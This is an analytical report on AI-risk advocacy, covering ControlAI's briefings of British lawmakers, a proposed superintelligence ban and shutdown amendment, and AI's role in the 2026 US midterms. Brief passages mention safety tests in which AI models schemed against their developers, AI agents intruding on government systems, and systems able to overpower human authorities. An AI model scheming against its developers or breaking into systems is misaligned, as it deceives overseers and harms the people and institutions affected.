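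The briefing then explains why the signatories are worried. Engineers do not write an AI system's behaviour line by line. They train a neural network on large amounts of data, and nobody fully understands the result. García Martínez gives examples from safety tests in which AI models schemed against their developers. He also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that they are safe before anyone uses them. Lawmakers also hear about a YouGov poll, commissioned with ControlAI, in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. The briefing route therefore also uses public opinion, although a poll like this does not measure salience.

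Some lawmakers suspect that company bosses exaggerate the danger to attract investors. García Martínez replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that other employees risked losing shares worth millions. One lawmaker thought a company's board would stop anything too dangerous. Another asked what they were supposed to do, saying "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do". The team now suggests next steps earlier in the conversation.

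The first of these steps is to support a short campaign statement. It refers to the 2023 warning about extinction, says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. It doesn't mention a ban. Labour promised binding regulation in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is asking the government to do what it said it would.

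### Who signed

Staff and MPs who saw the statement early on told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". But by May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 lawmakers, and about one in three of them had agreed to support the statement.

García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* continues the count to February 2026, by which time more than 100 lawmakers had signed. Of the first 140 introductory briefings, 126 were with lawmakers and 14 were only with their staff. MPs accounted for 42%, peers (members of the unelected House of Lords) for 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for most of the rest. Party made little difference to how the meetings went. A person's background mattered more, such as experience in computing or work on environmental problems that also require countries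 to cooperate.

The latest detailed figures come from a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to lgonza, who co-wrote it, ControlAI had 125 supporters on 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two chambers, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. Peers never face an election, so they risk less by signing. By May, about 48.5% of the lawmakers who attended a meeting without already supporting the campaign had gone on to sign. Sobel, the MP behind the bill, wrote for PoliticsHome that he had joined a coalition of "over 125" lawmakers, so the total may not have grown much over the summer.

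García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to win. Numbers then rose steadily with each round of briefings until there were 40 or 50 supporters, after which they began introducing colleagues and growth sped up. The published figures fit this account. Between May 2025 and February 2026, the number of lawmakers García Martínez had briefed rose by about 55, while the number of supporters rose from roughly 25 to more than 100, so some of the new supporters must have been briefed earlier, briefed by someone else at ControlAI, or not briefed at all. Lawmakers may have taken cues from colleagues, as Zelizer found among office-mates. AI may also have been in the news more and come to seem less strange.

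Pressure from constituents played a small part. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent lawmakers more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza credits these with only five to ten signatures. The emails average about 15 for each of the 650 MPs. Friends of the Earth needed about 200 postcards to get one MP to sign its motion, so few MPs can have felt comparable pressure from ControlAI's subscribers.

### From the Lords to a shutdown power

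In December 2025, some MPs began using debates and articles to call for a ban on superintelligence. The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026. Lord Fairfax secured the first, on 8 January. In a transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record, a peer urges the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international agreement to ban it.

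In the second debate, on 29 January, another peer pointed to treaties that nearly every country has ratified, and to a British precedent that Baroness Harding had raised earlier that week. As the Parallel Parliament transcript records, the Warnock committee on fertility treatment proposed in the 1980s that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days, long before anyone could keep an embryo alive for that long. The precedent supports making a rule early, but it helps less with drafting one, because 14 days is easy to measure and there is no agreed way to tell when an AI system is about to become superintelligent.

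ControlAI's role in the debates is open to dispute. According to the forum post, it "spearheaded" both, but García Martínez mentions only being invited to one. Only members can put a debate on the Lords' agenda, but the campaign had briefed many peers and may well have suggested it.

The campaign had a clearer role in an amendment tabled on 18 March. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, drafted it with the group's input, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru cosponsored it. The amendment, NC12, would have changed the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. They could have used this power if an AI system was reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious harm to national security or severe harm to human life. Ministers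 would also have had to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence.

MPs had not considered the amendment by early May. By September the bill had reached the House of Lords, where peers were examining it in detail, according to Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters Bulletin* (2026). That month the government rejected proposals for an AI "kill switch", an idea much like Sobel's. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people could still obtain or develop it elsewhere (Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which reposts a BBC report).

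### A bill without the government

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced ControlAI's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. It went much further than the statement most of ControlAI's supporters had signed. Its stated purpose is to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and to monitor and restrict the technologies that could lead to it.

Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons, summarises the rest. The bill covers AI systems that could seriously damage national security because they could get round or overpower the human authorities responsible for it. It would create criminal offences, with large fines or prison sentences, and require the government to seek a global ban. Defining superintelligence by what it could do to the authorities avoids an argument about how to measure intelligence. But a regulator would have to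 judge what a system could do before it existed, which is presumably why the bill also covers earlier stages of development.

Bills from individual MPs, known as private members' bills, seldom become law because the government controls most of the Commons timetable and leaves only 13 Fridays for them in a normal session. Twenty MPs who win a ballot get first claim on this time. Sobel instead used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP make a short speech proposing a new law and then puts the bill in the queue behind those of the ballot winners.

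If the Commons has not reached a private member's bill by 2.30 p.m. on the Friday it is scheduled for, any MP can block it by calling out "object". If MPs do reach it, opponents can talk until time runs out unless 100 MPs vote to end the debate, which is difficult because most MPs are in their constituencies on Fridays. If the government supports the bill, it can provide more time. Without that help, such bills mostly draw attention to an issue, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) explained the day before Sobel's speech.

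ControlAI then published a letter, dated 11 September, in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to pursue an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service and politicians from at least four parties among the signatories. If all the signatories had also signed the earlier statement, they made up about three-quarters of ControlAI's 93 backers at Westminster. Most of those who supported regulation may therefore have been willing to support a ban, but some probably were not.

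The government said the bill was not the right approach. It had already ruled out supporting a ban on the day Sobel introduced the bill, though it said it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

The bill's second reading, when MPs can first debate its principles at length, was set for Friday 13 November. It is unclear whether MPs reached the bill that day, but without the government's support it had almost no chance of going further. Friends of the Earth's draft climate bill succeeded only because ministers later passed a bill of their own.

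The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to lead a debate on 19 November, billed as the first in the Commons on regulating advanced AI (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). He wanted the government to restrict superintelligence and seek an international agreement to control it. According to *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026), he was expected to make that case on the evening of 26 October. The different dates mean that either there were two debates or the first was postponed.

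According to the forum post, by May a committee of backbench MPs had approved a debate on advanced AI. If that was Lake's debate, the request came long before the September letter. Backbench debates let MPs question a minister in public, but they don't oblige the government to act.

### Objections from two sides

Ministers have publicly acknowledged the possibility of superintelligence. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, wrote that the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Lord Leong, answering for the government in the Lords on 3 February, said some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, according to Parallel Parliament.

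The government's first objection, in a Lords answer on 26 January, was that people still disagreed about the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone could build it (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). The disagreement is real, but it is a better argument against a badly defined offence than against preparing for the possibility of superintelligence, since governments plan for pandemics without knowing which virus will cause the next one.

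Their second objection was the harm to growth and innovation. The government promised to legislate "where necessary" but carefully, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and in July it told peers it was bringing forward a "regulation for growth" bill. Ministers also pointed to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models (Westminster Brief, 2026).

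A third objection, raised in the kill-switch decision, is that Britain can't solve the problem alone. This is partly right, since a company could move its research abroad. ControlAI's bill partly addresses the objection by requiring the government to seek a treaty, and a British ban would still matter because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But a country that bans superintelligence before others do loses some bargaining power, because it has less to offer them in return for their own bans.

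Other critics wanted more regulation of AI but thought superintelligence was the wrong place to start. In the Lords on 4 June, Lord Holmes called for a bill covering every sector, so that citizens, consumers, artists and investors could have a say over their data and the decisions AI makes about them. Lord McNally then said his committee's briefings on AI seemed to come "from two directions", one of them the technology companies (Parallel Parliament).

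In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also asked for a comprehensive AI bill. It said existing laws were not equipped for the technology and demanded a new system of oversight in law (The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026)). That same month, PoliticsHome's *We must legislate to ensure the AI revolution delivers for us all* (2026), an opinion article, acknowledged claims that AI would destroy humanity but asked how technology was working for people now.

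The case for putting present harms first is that their victims can describe what happened. A ban on systems that don't yet exist wouldn't help someone who loses a job or a benefit because of a faulty algorithm, or who finds a fake sexual image of themselves online. Parliament also passes few laws on any one technology, so a narrow bill on superintelligence could use up the only opportunity for years. ControlAI would answer that laws on present harms can be corrected later if they fail, while a loss of control might not be reversible.

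In practice the two causes have helped each other. García Martínez says that sexualised deepfakes made some lawmakers doubt whether existing laws were adequate and want to know more about AI. Warnings about loss of control also reached lawmakers through the Joint Committee on Human Rights. It took evidence from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody will be able to control superintelligence, and from Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work.

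### Compared with eight earlier campaigns

The forum post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 supporters in 16 months is a lot. It concludes that ControlAI recruited lawmakers at or near the fastest rate, with fewer staff and fewer advantages than any comparable campaign. It recommends ControlAI to donors.

The writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The writers disclose all this and invite criticism, but readers should still treat the post as a case for funding from people close to the campaign.

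Two of the eight campaigns can't be compared directly with the others, because Greenpeace collected pledges from voters and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors. For the other six, the table uses the post's figures to calculate how many lawmakers each campaign recruited per year, in total and per person working on Parliament.

| Campaign | Lawmakers | Years | Per year | Per year, per parliamentary worker |
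|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 1.3 | 94 | 31 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 | 118 | 6–12 |
| People's Pledge (for an EU referendum) | 87 | 1 | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour (for a climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5.5 | 45 | 22–45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 | 3 | 17 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 | 9 | 2–3 |
| Results UK (against poverty) | 375 | 40 | 9 | 1–2 |

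On these figures, the Big Ask was faster, and the post understates its speed because all 412 signatures came in the first 18 months, or about 275 a year. ControlAI does well per employee, but Zero Hour may have done better, depending on whether it had one or two people working on Parliament.

ControlAI's rate also depends on the start date. It is 94 a year counting from December 2024, the start date used in the post, but about 75 counting from September 2024, when García Martínez says the briefings began.

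Joining Results UK's parliamentary groups requires less commitment than publicly warning of human extinction, which could embarrass an MP. The post rightly credits ControlAI for taking on an unfamiliar subject. When the campaign began, only one serving legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. However, 32 of the 125 signatories sit in devolved legislatures, which can't pass a law for the whole UK.

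None of this shows that fast recruitment leads to new policy. The Big Ask gathered the most signatures and got its law, though competition between the parties contributed a great deal. Zero Hour has persuaded twice as many lawmakers as the People's Pledge did, but its bill has not become law, whereas Britain held the EU referendum that the People's Pledge wanted. The People's Pledge had help from the 81 Conservative MPs who defied their party to vote for a referendum in October 2011, and 61% of the public already favoured one before the campaign began.

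The two Conservative groups show even more clearly that the number of supporters can be a poor guide to policy. At its peak, the Conservative Environment Network included more than a third of the party's MPs, while the Net Zero Scrutiny Group, which opposed climate policy, had about 50 documented signatories. The party's leader then abandoned the net zero target. No formula based on so few campaigns, all hand-picked and most of them fairly successful, could be reliable. But in these cases, whether party leaders had a reason to act seems to have mattered more than how many names a campaign collected.

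### Did the briefings persuade anyone?

ControlAI had no control group, and the figures on meetings and signatures were reported by the campaign itself. A high rate of support after meetings can also overstate the meetings' effect, because lawmakers who already agree may be more likely to accept an invitation.

A campaign could slightly exceed ControlAI's early success rate of one in three without changing anybody's mind. Suppose it invites 1,000 lawmakers, of whom 100 are already worried about AI and would sign if asked. Half of those 100 accept a meeting, but only a tenth of the other 900 do. The campaign holds 140 meetings (50 + 90) and collects 50 signatures, a success rate of 36%.

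ControlAI's real campaign probably did better than this imaginary one. Most of the lawmakers it met knew little about AI, so few are likely to have had a firm opinion about superintelligence. But some signed by email or before their meeting properly began, which suggests that an invitation and a list of famous names were sometimes enough to get a signature. ControlAI could have tested the campaign's effect by inviting lawmakers in random order and comparing those already invited with those still waiting. It could also have checked whether the invited lawmakers raised the subject in Parliament more often, which would have been better evidence than a signature.

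The best evidence so far that the campaign had an effect is that members of Parliament took up specific proposals that ControlAI had written or helped to write. The best evidence for the Big Ask's effect is similar. Growing worry about AI might have produced some bill in 2026 without the campaign, but probably not one containing ControlAI's definition of superintelligence. This is good evidence that the campaign shaped what its supporters asked for, but weaker evidence about how many lawmakers would have been concerned without it.

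### September and after

Several other events drew attention to AI in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, and there were reports of AI agents intruding on government systems. BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, which summarises a *Guardian* report, links the lawmakers' letter to warnings from experts, including an Anthropic employee, that superintelligence had a more than 10% chance of wiping out humanity. Financial regulators had also begun to warn about the security risks of the newest models.

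These were focusing events, and they reached many people who had never met ControlAI. The campaign replies that it had built its support before they happened. It had more than 100 supporters in February and 125 in May, which bears this out. Sobel's shutdown amendment also came six months before the September events, and a bill of this kind takes time to draft.

That answers the claim that the September events produced the supporters, but they may still explain why the bill and the letter got so much attention, or why some lawmakers who had supported regulation were now willing to call for a ban. In Kingdon's terms, the events may have opened a policy window for a proposal that was already prepared.

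According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), ministers still couldn't agree in early October on how far new rules should go or which risks they should cover. In mid-November, a select committee led by the Labour MP Liam Byrne published a report on AI safety, *Guardrails for Growth*. The report was the committee's own work, not a ControlAI initiative.

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan for Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work,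 and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

This was a considerable change of tone, and some of it resembles what the lawmakers had asked for in September. But Burnham did not propose a ban, and he asked companies to be transparent without announcing a law to require it. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. The lawmakers asked for something similar that month, but we can't tell from this whether they influenced him.

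When Byrne questioned him, Burnham said his intervention had come from conversations with the leading AI companies, AISI and other leaders, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). AISI had just written to warn him that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and some people in the industry had told him that governments needed to step in. He also said organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. One recent attack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and the government suspected that AI tools had made it possible. Byrne thought the prime minister's principles echoed his own committee's report.

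Burnham's account may leave out any influence campaigners had, because a prime minister has reasons to credit officials and foreign leaders instead. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May 2026, and its supporters had spent months asking ministers about superintelligence. This could have made it easier for Burnham to talk about loss of control without sounding eccentric.

But ControlAI had focused on backbenchers and peers, who can ask questions but can't set government policy. The forum post counts at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. If Burnham's account is right, the most influential briefing came from the government's own experts at AISI. Rishi Sunak had set up AISI in 2023,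 about a year before ControlAI began asking for meetings.

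## AI risk and the 2026 US midterm elections

ControlAI briefed British lawmakers who had heard little about AI from their voters. In the United States, AI became an election issue in 2026. Candidates ran advertisements about it, towns voted on data centres, and investors in AI companies spent tens of millions of dollars to influence which politicians would regulate those companies.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November. According to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026), they took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, including their first in Kansas since 1932. They also flipped more than 40 House seats. A president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, and most voters seemed "exhausted and exasperated" by Donald Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*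 (2026), which drew on a survey of voters in all 50 states. AI was at most one of several causes of gains this large.

### Worried, and in favour of rules

In an AP-NORC poll from early October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast" (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). People can give that answer because they fear for their jobs, dislike fake videos or expect machines to take over, so the result is weak evidence of how common any one of these worries is.

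A Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, which ran for six days up to 5 October, found that most thought neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and wanted new regulations (Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026)). According to a Taiwanese report on the poll, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), 57% of voters, including a third of Republicans, thought this of the administration and 54% thought it of Congress, while 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation.

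In the same poll, 62% worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, while 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers. Fewer said the same of competition from foreign workers (74%), big companies (73%) or illegal immigration (60%). The poll came weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the reports of AI agents breaking into government systems, so these worries may have been unusually high at the time.

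In another survey, over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). But *What the public really thinks about AI* cites a Gallup poll in which 79% of Americans said it was important for the United States to have the world's most advanced AI. Someone can sincerely want AI to slow down and America to lead, though a law that slows AI may have to risk America's lead.

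Neither party had a clear advantage on AI before the election. In a September poll by the *New York Times* and Siena, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on the issue and 40% trusted Democrats more. Democrats led on every other subject in the poll (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). If AI policy had been deciding votes then, it would not have favoured the party that later won by a landslide.

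### Under 1% or 56%

Estimates of how much AI mattered to voters range from almost nobody to more than half, depending on how the pollster asked.

| Poll | What voters had to do | Share for AI |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena, October | Name, in their own words, the issue most important to their vote | Under 0.5% |
| The same pollsters, battleground states | The same | Under 1% |
| Cygnal, after the election | Choose what drove their vote | 1% |
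| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Pick the most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| NBC exit poll | Rate AI and data centres as a factor in their vote | 56% "crucial" or "major" |

The October figures come from *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published by the AI newsletter *Transformer*. AI and data centres tied for 19th place in the national *Times*/Siena poll, while 22% of voters named the economy. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option" in his survey (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) attributes the 56% figure to NBC.

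These results are consistent, because voters who rate issues one at a time can call every issue crucial instead of having to choose one. If 100 voters each rate ten issues and call six of them major factors, the average issue scores 60%. When the same voters have to choose a single issue, the average falls to 10%, although nobody has changed their mind. A score of 56% may not be high for a rating question, because *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more voters cited government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war than cited AI.

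An open question like *Times*/Siena's has the opposite fault, because it can miss concern about AI. A voter who says "the economy" may be thinking of a job that AI could take, and one who says "the cost of living" may be thinking of an electricity bill that went up when a data centre arrived. Hashim and colleagues think AI mattered mostly by adding to worries about corruption, jobs and bills.

The low figures are more relevant for campaigners who need votes to depend on the issue. In a House district where 300,000 people vote, 0.5% is 1,500 people, and some of them would never switch parties. The rest could still decide a very close race. Brad Carson, who leads the pro-regulation network Public First, says politics is about "stitching together intense voters", and Hashim and colleagues point out that abortion and gun safety were never top-five issues for most Americans either. But those causes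 have had decades to build organisations that tell their supporters how to vote, and AI safety campaigners have only just started.

Salience had probably risen over the year. Around the start of 2026, only 3% of respondents in an AP-NORC poll mentioned AI, social media or any other technology when they could name *five* problems for the government to work on. By October, the same percentage in the Reuters/Ipsos poll picked AI as the single most important problem. (The samples and questions differ, so the comparison is rough.)

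### Warnings about extinction

Campaigners disagree about whether to mention extinction. Some think it sounds absurd, and others worry that it distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested for this distraction in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, as a cause of present-day problems or as beneficial, and then answered questions about various risks.

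The headlines about catastrophic risks made participants more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms, which helps anyone who wants to campaign on both. But participants were more concerned about present harms to begin with, and the headlines did not reverse that.

These experiments, like those on climate and antibiotic messages, measured people's answers immediately, so they can't show whether the concern would last or change anyone's vote. There is much less evidence on whether warnings about loss of control raise support for particular laws. The experiments on other risks give modest grounds for hope, since the best climate message raised policy support slightly and frightening messages about antibiotics worked better when they included advice. An AI warning that names a bill might therefore work better than one that only frightens people, but this assumes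 that a finding about illness also applies to politics.

The two largest AI spending networks put more than $50 million into nearly 50 races, but their advertisements "largely avoided" AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026), presumably because campaigners thought other subjects would win more votes. A few smaller efforts ran advertisements about AI, including one in Montana that showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Nobody ran that advertisement as an experiment, so its effect is unknown.

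### Data centres on the ballot

Data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI systems, were a much more local issue for voters. The side that wanted to restrict them won 40 of 41 local votes on 3 November. Nearly 20 of the votes were in Ohio, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, imposed conditions on large operators that ask for tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

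Public pressure succeeded in nearly all of these votes, and unlike poll answers, the votes changed the rules. The 41 do not represent the country, because places where people already objected to a project were probably the most likely to hold a vote. But opposition was also broad nationally. Semafor reported that around 70% of Americans told Gallup they would oppose a data centre in their area, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes similarly large majorities among people who had just voted.

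The objections mostly concern electricity bills, water, land and tax breaks. PBS reports that some governors have suspended tax exemptions, other states want data centres to pay for their own power, and New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year ban on large data centres. In Texas the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, told regulators to make sure residents weren't paying for the industry's electricity, but his party still lost the governorship. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won there and in Ohio and Georgia, three states that had long had Republican governors (PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026)).

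Anger about a data centre may not turn into support for controlling superintelligence, because the underlying issues have little in common. A company can satisfy the neighbours by building its own power plant, paying more tax or moving to another county, but none of that makes its AI any easier to control.

Data centres also divide politicians by party more than AI safety does. *Newsweek* scored every member of Congress on AI from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, but the parties were close together on safety, jobs, regulation and national security (*Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms*, 2026). A journalist interviewed by PBS likewise said that AI policy, unlike abortion, had no settled party lines. Safety campaigners who align themselves with opponents of data centres could gain supporters but lose Republicans who agree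 with them about safety.

One concern might still help the other in a few ways, including through distrust of the industry. Cygnal's respondents put AI last among the things that drove their votes, but when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they placed AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic candidates, said voters weren't angry about any one thing AI had done but felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control". That feeling might make someone receptive to the idea of a rogue AI, though it is not the same as fearing one.

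Politicians can also connect voters' everyday concerns to policy on catastrophic AI risk. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate seat, called AI the most important issue of the election and tied it to jobs and the cost of living. He also wants a federal agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence. Michigan voters who backed him because of their electricity bills also elected a supporter of that ban, whether or not they had heard of it. Alarm about thalidomide helped pass the 1962 US drug law in much the same way.

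Restrictions on data centres could also slow AI development. The day after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors of temporary bans that might affect about 45% of planned American data centre capacity. Such bans would delay some training of larger models, unless companies built elsewhere, but would not make the models that companies did train any safer.

### The money

A *super PAC* is a committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates. Several dealt with AI in 2026, and they took opposing sides.

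| Group | Who is behind it | What it wants | General election, according to Gage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Light rules, and one federal law that overrides the states' | Lost all three of its competitive races; won mostly safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to its non-profit arm); Anthropic's chief executive and researchers | Binding rules for the leading AI developers | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
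| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees, teachers' and professors' unions | To make AI money a liability for candidates | All five of its targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Rob Flaherty, from Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | To make Democrats the party that opposes the industry | All six of its targets lost |

The two biggest networks each took money from a leading AI company or its senior people. Anthropic has a stated concern about safety, but it also has a commercial interest in the result, since rules it already follows might cost its rivals more. OpenAI's president has an equally clear interest in light rules.

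Estimates of this spending vary. Curi's figure of over $50 million covers only spending by Leading the Future and Public First before polling day. Gage counts $72.3 million up to 6 November, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports $79 million across 68 seats, using a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The trackers presumably differ over which committees count as AI groups.

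Published spending figures also draw on records that become available at different times. In the South Carolina Senate race, the industry's network spent or gave $3.2 million to help the Republican, Darline Graham, according to official filings, $4.5 million according to *Newsweek* and $4.8 million according to other press reports. Committees did not have to file their post-election reports until 3 December.

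Leading the Future started with around $100 million and had just over $20 million left. The spending on candidates in Gage's count is far less than the difference. That count covers only "independent expenditures", which pay for messages that openly urge people to vote for or against somebody. It excludes salaries, polling and general advertising about AI policy.

Elon Musk gave more than $400 million during the campaign, about five times what all the AI super PACs spent combined.

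### A primary that both sides could claim

The most expensive AI contest was the June Democratic primary for Congress in New York's 12th district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. An early attack advertisement said such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", as WYSU (2026) reported.

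The industry spent $8 million on the race and Bores lost, so Leading the Future could count a win. But Micah Lasher, who won the nomination, had also backed the law the industry was attacking. He cosponsored the RAISE Act and supports a temporary ban on new data centres (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)).

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, argues that the attacks helped Bores. Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and he finished within a few thousand votes of winning. But Calvin is not neutral, and Bores also had $15 million of supportive advertising, which would normally raise an unknown candidate's poll numbers.

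### Win rates in a landslide

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together have the most impressive record. Between them, they targeted ten candidates, and all ten lost. Their lists total eleven names because both included Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a very bad year for the party.

Groups tend to pick targets who look beatable. Suppose each of those nine had an 85% chance of losing without any AI advertising. The chance that all nine would lose is then 0.85⁹, or about 23%, so it would not be surprising if they all lost. The real figure would be higher, because a national swing pushes all the candidates in the same direction. The defeat of the tenth target, Jimmy Gomez of California, is more informative because he is a Democrat and the national swing can't explain it, but many other factors could explain the result of a single race.

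Public First's results are the most informative, since it backed candidates from both parties with similar amounts of money and for similar purposes. Of the candidates Gage lists, all four Democrats won, but only one of the five Republicans did. In Florida's 25th district, Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer, and Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won. A candidate's party predicted these results much better than their backers in the AI industry did.

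The number of losses depends on which races are considered competitive. Gage counts three competitive races for Leading the Future, all of which it lost. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only South Carolina. Neither includes Florida's 25th, although both networks spent money there.

*Newsweek*'s own analysis has a similar weakness. Of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election, 13 (87%) were AI boosters on its scorecard. That figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also 87%, the losses are not evidence that voters punished boosters.

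In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on how Americans vote in general elections is zero. They found that campaigns were more able to persuade voters in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. If AI money changed a result in 2026, it more likely did so in a June primary than in the November general election.

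A super PAC can also influence politicians without swaying any voters. A member of Congress who expects an $8 million attack may quietly drop a bill, which wouldn't show up in the super PAC's win rate. Hashim thinks the industry's losses will make members less afraid of such attacks. That seems plausible, although Leading the Future says it is preparing for 2028 and still has money.

### Four readings

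People in the AI industry denied that voters had rejected the industry, as Landymore (2026) describes in *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them*. Before the vote, industry-backed groups had argued that people don't dislike AI enough to vote on it, and that safety groups would take credit for victories that had other causes. Polls that ask voters to name a single issue support both arguments. The arguments fit less well with 40 defeats in 41 local votes. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

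Safety campaigners celebrated the results, which Public First called a "crushing blow" to the AI industry's efforts against regulation. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against an uncontrolled race to build advanced AI, published a statement headed "The pro-human movement is winning" (Kleinman (2026), in *Statement*). Hiscott and Hendrycks, who write for the Center for AI Safety, called the election a success for advocates of regulation but said it was unclear how strongly AI had affected the results for Congress.

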